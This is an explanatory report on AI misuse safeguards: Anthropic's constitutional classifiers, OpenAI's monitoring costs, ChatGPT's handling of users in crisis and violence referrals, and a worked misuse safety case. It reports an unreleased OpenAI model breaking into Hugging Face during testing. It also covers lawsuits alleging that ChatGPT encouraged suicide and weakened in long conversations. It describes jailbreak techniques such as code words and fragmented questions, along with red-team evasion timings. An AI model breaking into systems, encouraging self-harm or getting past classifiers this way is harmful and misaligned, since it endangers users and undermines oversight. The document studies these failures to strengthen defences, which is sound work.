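Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are themselves language models. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, which permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model write requests and answers that fit each category, then rephrased, translated and disguised them. They trained the classifiers on the resulting examples. One classifier checked every incoming request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it at any token.

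The classifiers use a lot of computing power because they have to process all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. If traffic triples, the computing power they need triples too.

The 2025 paper is best known for three results: more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, 0.38% more refusals and 23.7% more computing. The red-teaming result comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The other two come from a later version that needed less computing, covered only chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), made the same distinction.

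The refusal figure for the lower-compute version represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it, or they could make the model use innocent code words for dangerous chemicals. A classifier that sees only the answer may miss the code words. The team therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request, but it used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers.

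They recovered the cost by checking in two stages. The first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer (its activations). For each token, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. In training, the researchers averaged the score before conversion over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. For one open model, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

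If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

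| | 2025 prototype | 2025 cheaper version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing | High, no figure given | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Attackers | People, about 4,700 hours | Automated attacks | People, about 1,700 hours |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers | No attack answered all eight questions at that level |

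The saving in computing appears real, although the fall from 24% to 1% compares different models. The 1% figure, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while the 23.7% figure applied to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing to run. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the two designs directly and reported that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old one. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, this roughly agrees with the 1% estimate.

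Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the old design in production, it refused only 0.073% of requests. Compared with that rate, the drop is only about a third.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 on the new. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed half the questions and the payment scheme between campaigns.

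Bounty hunters may not be the most capable attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

For a company short of capacity, the lower computing overhead may matter more than the modest gain in robustness. Classifiers that add 23.7% to computing use take up about a fifth of the total, so a company facing 1.7 times the demand it planned for would be seriously tempted to switch them off. If they add only 1%, switching them off frees almost nothing. Anthropic published the more efficient design in January 2026, weeks before the outages became frequent.

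The two-stage design makes the load harder to predict. If traffic triples and the share of suspicious requests doubles from 5.5% to 11%, perhaps because people are sharing a new jailbreak, the second stage must process six times as many requests. A developer who plans capacity from average traffic would run short just when misuse was rising.

### OpenAI's 20% figure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring that takes much more computing power. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The new monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

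OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring requires extra computing equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. The percentage applies only to monitored inference (running a model to produce output), not to all of OpenAI's computing or to ordinary ChatGPT traffic. If monitored inference made up 30% of the company's computing, the monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share and will not pass the cost on to customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called the overhead "a fifth of the machine", which is true only of the monitored part.

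Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems check for different things, so the gap between 20% and 1% does not show that OpenAI's monitoring is inefficient. Both begin with a check of the model's activations at every token, which takes little computation. Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for weapons information. OpenAI's monitoring checks whether a model is stealing data or breaking into systems, and its later stages examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, which probably accounts for much of the computation it uses.

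### Choices in an overload

Suppose a service can check 1 billion requests a day but receives 1.2 billion. As in the earlier example, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the classifier is the only safeguard.

| Invented scenario | Requests refused for lack of checking | Harmful requests that pass each day |
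|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity to check everything | None | 120 |
| Turn away the excess | 200 million | 100 |
| Check a random billion and let the rest through | None | 2,100 |
| Classifier stops and the service fails open | None | 12,000 |
| Classifier stops and the service fails closed | 1.2 billion | None |

A developer that turns users away when capacity is short can keep its safety promise, but it fails to provide the service it promised customers. Anthropic's session limits did this mildly, by pushing some use into quieter hours. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced temporary limits on how many images people could make with ChatGPT's new image generator because demand was so high. A developer can also drop a whole product. The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided in 2026 to close Sora, its video app, partly to free computing for coding and business tools.

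Slowing everyone down is gentler than the other choices, but it works only for short peaks. In the example, the queue would grow by 200 million requests a day, so if the surge lasted weeks, the developer would eventually have to make one of those other choices.

When the service in the table samples its traffic, it still checks five requests in six, but the number of harmful answers rises from 120 to 2,100 because the remaining sixth has no protection. A developer could do better by checking the riskiest traffic first, if it knows which traffic that is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke into Hugging Face was unmonitored because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

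In a two-stage system, the second stage may fail while the first keeps working. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, failing closed would mean refusing the 5.5% of traffic that the first-stage probe finds suspicious, about 110 times the normal refusal rate. Failing open would let through the requests that most need a second look. A developer might instead rely temporarily on the probe alone. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe was almost as robust as the separate Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

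At least one company has published a rule for this situation. As of October 2024, Microsoft's product documentation page *Content filtering* told customers of its Azure OpenAI Service that if the filter was down or too slow, their request would "still complete without content filtering". A surge in demand could therefore let requests through unfiltered by slowing the filter down. Microsoft attached an error message to each unfiltered answer so that a customer's software could discard it. This helps a responsible business protect its users, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants the harmful answer.

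Under a rule in OpenAI's August post, staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitoring raises its most serious alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The post does not explain what happens if the monitoring itself stops working.

It is unclear whether any developer's safety framework specifies what should happen when a classifier is unavailable. Most of the frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, and a developer could in principle treat the loss of a classifier as one of them. The AI Security Institute recommends wording under which safeguards "must prevent" a given misuse. That wording has no exception for periods of high demand, so a developer that adopted it and then let requests through unchecked when a classifier was unavailable would be breaking its promise.

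## ChatGPT and users in crisis: long conversations and the decision to call the police

A safeguard can weaken even when the developer has enough computing capacity and nobody is attacking it. OpenAI had safeguards for ChatGPT users who were suicidal or seemed to be planning violence, but they had serious gaps. The company has admitted that its protections for suicidal users may become less reliable during a long conversation. It has also struggled to decide what to do about users who seem to be planning violence. In June 2025 it banned one such user without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

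### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards for people in distress. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also trained ChatGPT to direct anyone who expressed suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Classifiers were meant to block answers that went against this training.

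In the same post, dated 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many messages over a long period.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in more detail. The training can't literally wear off during a conversation, because the model's weights don't change. But the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of intimate messages, the established tone may therefore influence the next reply more than the safety training does. A developer that tests mainly on short exchanges may not notice this before release. A long conversation also gives the model more chances to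 make a mistake, just as an attacker's repeated requests do.

A classifier might catch the model's mistake, but OpenAI reported that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. This may be especially likely when risk builds gradually because, as OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026, a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a longer pattern. The model and the classifier could then both fail in the same conversation, and the classifier would add less protection than a developer might expect.

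These users also differ from the attackers red-teamers usually imitate. Most are not trying to get past a safeguard, so a test built around jailbreaks could miss the problem.

### Raine v. OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published that post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care.

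According to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, because it already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is true, the safeguard was missing by choice and not because of a technical limitation.

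OpenAI denies the allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that if Adam's death can be attributed to any cause, one cause was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of its safeguards. The company had been training models to handle suicidal users for two years before he died, so it foresaw that such people would use ChatGPT. It may not have foreseen that the safeguards would weaken as a conversation went on. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" about this weakness, but it did not say when. Its test results and internal messages from before April 2025 would be much better evidence of what it knew.

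The public may eventually see more of Adam's conversations. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update to its statement on the litigation, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

The case is at an early stage. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered it to proceed together with similar suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge was assigned. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the judge had only begun to plan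 how to handle them. No court had found by then that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the violations they allege are similar to claims that states had recently settled with Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints.

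### How many users show signs of crisis

Soon after its August admission, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company promised parental controls within a month and said it would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October it released its first estimates of how many people these measures might affect.

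According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. With 1.2 billion, the same rate would give 1.8 million, though the rate might change as different people start using ChatGPT.

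The estimates are very sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. Any conversations it missed would make the true figure higher. OpenAI compared the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and warned that its estimates might change substantially. The figures do not show how many of these people were in distress before they opened ChatGPT, or whether it helped them.

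OpenAI also gave similar estimates for people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania and for people who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

| OpenAI's October 2025 results | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
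| Desired answers in hard tests, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Desired answers in hard tests, updated GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

### Whether later models did better

The lower half of the table shows how OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For each topic, an automated grader scored the model's behaviour in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and its predecessors, including GPT-4o. OpenAI had earlier admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

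All these measures improved, but the gains in real use were sometimes smaller than the gains in tests. On psychosis and mania, undesired answers in the hard tests fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real conversations. For real use, the company gave only the percentage reduction, not the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many distressed users still received a bad answer. OpenAI deliberately chose test cases that the model was likely to get wrong, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm shouldn't be applied to 1.2 million people.

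Clinicians also disagreed about what a good answer was, and their ratings matched only 71–77% of the time. A score of 91% from the automated grader therefore means that the model usually followed OpenAI's written guidelines. Experts had reviewed these guidelines, but no guidelines can settle every clinical disagreement.

To test for the weakness it had admitted in August, OpenAI created a separate set of long conversations based on real situations. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's post did not define "reliable", which could mean that 95% of whole conversations were safe or only that 95% of individual replies were. In the second case, if failures were independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments would be free of failures only 36% of the time. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes intended to help ChatGPT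 notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

Outside tests of the newer protections have been less favourable. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more safeguards and notifications for parents. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the idea but asked for evidence that it worked. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which had published their article, reported that this version often alerted parents late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. These failures of the alerts do not show whether ChatGPT's answers were safe.

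A newer lawsuit concerns conversations after the October 2025 improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months, and that 23 days before his death he asked it directly about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that nobody alerted them. OpenAI's parental alerts depend on linked accounts, so it matters whether the family had set them up. If the parents' allegations are accurate, the updated safeguards still failed in the kind of long conversation OpenAI had tried to make safer.

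### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing gun violence. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then attacked the town's secondary school, killing a teacher and five pupils and injuring more than two dozen others, according to Dupré in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. She also killed herself.

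OpenAI concluded in 2025 that the account did not meet its standard for calling the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes that standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended the decision on the evidence available at the time. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

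The attack came eight months after the ban, so the danger in June may not have been imminent. If so, the threshold itself was the problem, because it excluded someone who was dangerous but had no immediate plan. But The Next Web reports that the employees who wanted to call the police saw signs of an imminent risk. They and the company's leaders apparently read the same conversations and came to opposite conclusions, which suggests that the threshold left a lot to individual judgement.

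The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for detecting banned users who returned, and promised to strengthen it. Dupré adds that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged people to open new accounts after losing old ones. Even a ban that works leaves the company unable to monitor someone it considers dangerous.

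### How the threshold changed

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. This wording left the company free not to refer anyone. The post also appeared two months after Van Rootselaar's ban, so OpenAI could argue that it had broken no published promise in her case. It had monitored, reviewed and banned the account, much as the post later described.

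By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers could consider a referral even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a firmer promise, saying "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It dropped the words "serious physical" but kept "imminent and credible", so referrals still depend heavily on how reviewers interpret that phrase.

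O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", apparently before the attack. If so, the company relaxed its threshold without applying the new one to a case that had already divided its staff. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that Solomon later asked Altman to reassess every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year for possible referral to Canada's federal police. A routine review of old cases after each change in the criteria might have caught this one.

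Canada's ministers had left their first meeting with OpenAI disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. Later that month, OpenAI explained its referral policy in a post that did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Seven lawsuits from victims' families became public the next day.

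*More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that surviving students, teachers and other staff filed 30 more suits in September. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped and encouraged Van Rootselaar to plan the attack. This unproven allegation goes well beyond the failure to call the police.

OpenAI takes a narrower view of its responsibilities in court than its public statements might suggest. It was sued over the 2025 Florida State University shooting, whose accused gunman had also used ChatGPT. The company argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can promise to notify the police and still deny that the law requires it to. But if courts accept OpenAI's argument, people harmed when it fails to refer a dangerous user to the police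 may have no legal remedy.

### Earlier referral, privacy and false alarms

Before the attack, OpenAI's staff disagreed about how often to involve the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees discussed roughly ten cases. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its legal team argued for more privacy. The company held that too much enforcement could also do harm, for example if an unannounced police visit distressed a young person and their family.

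One case they discussed shows how difficult these decisions are. A teenager in Texas had spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. He had named types of victims and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not contact the police. Employees knew of no violence he had committed since, but that doesn't show the decision was right. The details he gave seem like strong grounds for a referral, and the company had referred a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

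How sure a company should be before it calls the police depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to send the police to someone harmless. Suppose an attack is 99 times as bad as a mistaken police visit. If a referral always prevented the attack, it would be worth referring anyone with more than a 1% chance of carrying one out. If the police could prevent only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and most people would say that a school shooting is far more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which favours a lower threshold.

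But false alarms also harm people whom the police never visit. If users believe that a company may report what they write, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people who might have accepted help. Others use it to write fiction or to talk through violent thoughts that they will never act on. Geist argued for more transparency from AI companies instead of more police reporting. In 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, although it was willing to refer threats against other people.

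The case for referring Van Rootselaar was nevertheless strong. Trained staff had read her conversations and thought she might hurt someone, so the concern did not rest on an automated flag alone. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but they could have compared the messages with information that OpenAI did not have. A rule that such disputed cases go to an outside expert would protect privacy better than reporting everyone a classifier flags.

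### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the 15 to 30 that Mint reported. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The increase probably reflects some combination of the looser criteria, better detection and more users.

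OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The company told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a court can't tell whether the chatbot encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

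In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone else. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it may also pause the account after several such chats. Ending the chat directly addresses the weakness of long conversations, because it does not rely on the model to keep refusing. As Constantin describes it, the rule covers harm to others but not suicide. This may be sensible, because cutting off a suicidal person could leave them feeling abandoned.

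OpenAI also said it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It said all users would get less detail about past mass attacks. Parents with linked accounts already receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for paused accounts.

The company has not yet published the Community Safety Report it announced that day. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and updates will follow every six months. OpenAI promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it did not commit to publishing referral counts by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends. To judge whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few, outsiders would also need to know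 how many referrals the police found baseless, and how many of the people OpenAI reviewed but did not report went on to hurt someone.

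## A worked safety case for safeguards against misuse

To decide whether a product is safe enough to release, a developer has to estimate how much harm will occur despite its safeguards and compare the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary AI developer. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the argument follows the institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards.

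### The claim and the people it covers

The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a certain class of misuse above a threshold. It could measure harm in deaths or financial damage per year. Its own tests showed that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so it can't argue that the assistant is unable to help with this misuse.

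To support the claim, the developer must show that the assistant could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The developer must then show that its safeguards, together with its plan for responding to new attacks, keep the risk from that route low enough. It must also show that it will keep the safeguards in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

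Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count it as an attempt when a novice works for more than two weeks towards causing large-scale harm. These definitions exclude skilled or well-funded groups, so the developer needs separate evidence that the assistant adds little to what those groups can already do.

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and checks customers' identities to make it harder for banned users to return. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, which the paper calls vulnerability patching.

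### Measuring an attacker's effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a malicious user would need. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they got the assistant to fulfil in a given amount of time.

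The developer wants these curves to overstate what a novice could do, so it hires red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and excludes anyone with shares in the company. They may use any jailbreak they find online and start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice would need answers in a particular order.

Account bans need a separate test because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

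The developer also adjusts when it patches, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in one sitting, whereas the experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. It therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### From effort to expected harm

The *uplift model* converts these measurements into expected harm per year. For any scenario, the formula is

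*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

which multiplies the number of attempts by the damage from each success and by the average chance of success. The uplift is the difference between two scenarios:

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

Here 0 stands for a world without the assistant and 2 for the assistant with safeguards. A third scenario, numbered 1, is the assistant without safeguards. The safeguards enter the calculation through

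*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

This means that a novice who fulfils *r* requests gets equally far with or without safeguards, but takes *E*(*r*) days longer with them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | 10 |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | 1,000 deaths |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time novices invest | Every attempt lasts 200 days |
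| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* days without the assistant | (*t*/20,000)² |
| *p*₁(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* days with the unguarded assistant | (*t*/1,000)² |
| *p*₂(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* days with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from *p*₁, *Q* and *E* |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day without safeguards | 3 |
| *E*(*r*) | Days spent evading safeguards to fulfil *r* requests | 3*r* |
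| Threshold | Highest acceptable uplift | 25 deaths a year |

Only *E*(*r*) comes from the red team. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities inform *p*₁ and *Q*, and experts estimate the rest. (The paper's formula for *R*₀ contains *p*₁, evidently a misprint for *p*₀.)

Some experiments can help estimate the success curves. In a study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virus experiment as those with only the internet. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of cyberattack tasks with 38 novices, participants given code assistance got nearly one step further on average. Both studies measured progress on part of a project, so experts still have to guess how much that progress raises the chance of completing the whole project.

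### A worked example

Suppose a novice needs six days to find a jailbreak. It works for one day, long enough for three requests, before the developer patches it, so each request requires two days of searching. Suppose also that the developer bans each account after ten requests, and that replacing an account takes ten days. This adds one day per request, for a total of three.

In 200 days, the novice can then fulfil 60 requests, spending 180 days on evading safeguards and 20 on everything else. Without safeguards, the same progress would take 20 days. The chance of success is therefore (20/1,000)², or 0.04%.

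| Invented scenario | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 1 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.04% | 4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 400 |

The uplift is three deaths a year, well under the threshold of 25. The safeguards keep it this low even though every novice gets 60 harmful answers, because the answers arrive too slowly to help much.

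The safety case must also allow for a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if someone releases a universal jailbreak that routine patches can't stop. In the simulation, novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as if the assistant had no safeguards.

That assumption seems realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated red-teaming found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities.

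In the example, if the safeguards fail for 30 days, an attempt that spans the failure has 170 slow days, equivalent to 17 unguarded days, and 30 fast days, for a total of 47 unguarded days. The chance of success rises to 0.22% and the uplift to 21.1 deaths a year, still below the threshold of 25. The uplift passes the threshold after 34 days. A developer that can reliably fix the problem or restrict access within 30 days can therefore defend its claim.

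### Changing one assumption at a time

| Invented scenario | Uplift while safeguards work | Uplift after a 30-day failure | Days of failure before uplift passes 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.0 | 21.1 | 34 |
| Twice as many attempts | 6.0 | 42.2 | 19 |
| Accounts last twice as long before a ban | 4.5 | 24.0 | 31 |
| Patches every two days | 7.2 | 28.5 | 26 |
| Patches every week | 16.0 | 41.3 | 12 |

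While the safeguards work, the uplift stays below 25 in every row. After a 30-day failure, it stays below 25 only in the rows for the original assumptions and the slower bans. The safety case fails under the other changes because they leave the developer too little time to respond.

The uplift model uses a fixed number of attempts per year, *a*. Doubling *a* immediately doubles the expected harm, and a surge in users could plausibly do this, so a developer whose user numbers are growing quickly would need to revise *a* often. The model also uses the same *a* with and without the assistant, so it leaves out any attempts that the assistant inspires.

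Slower patching does more damage than slower bans because it lets a novice use each jailbreak for longer. If the developer patches every two days, each jailbreak works for six requests instead of three, which halves the search time per request. With weekly patches, it works for 21.

A publicly shared jailbreak invalidates the safety case's conclusion if the developer takes too long to deal with it. The uplift reaches 53.8 deaths a year if the failure lasts 60 days, and 399 after 200 days if the developer never fixes it. By then, every attempt has had help without safeguards from the start.

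The example also treats all novices as equally good at evading safeguards. If half of them need one day per request and half need five, the average is still three, but the uplift rises from 3 to 12.3. After a 30-day failure, it reaches 33.5 and the safety case fails. The faster half gain much more than the slower half lose, so a developer that used only the red team's average time would underestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by treating *E*(*r*) as a random quantity.

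### Responding before risk passes the threshold

The imaginary developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps red-teaming it for as long as it is available. Red-teamers may search for months, and they watch social media and black markets as a malicious user would. If the estimate rises too far, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

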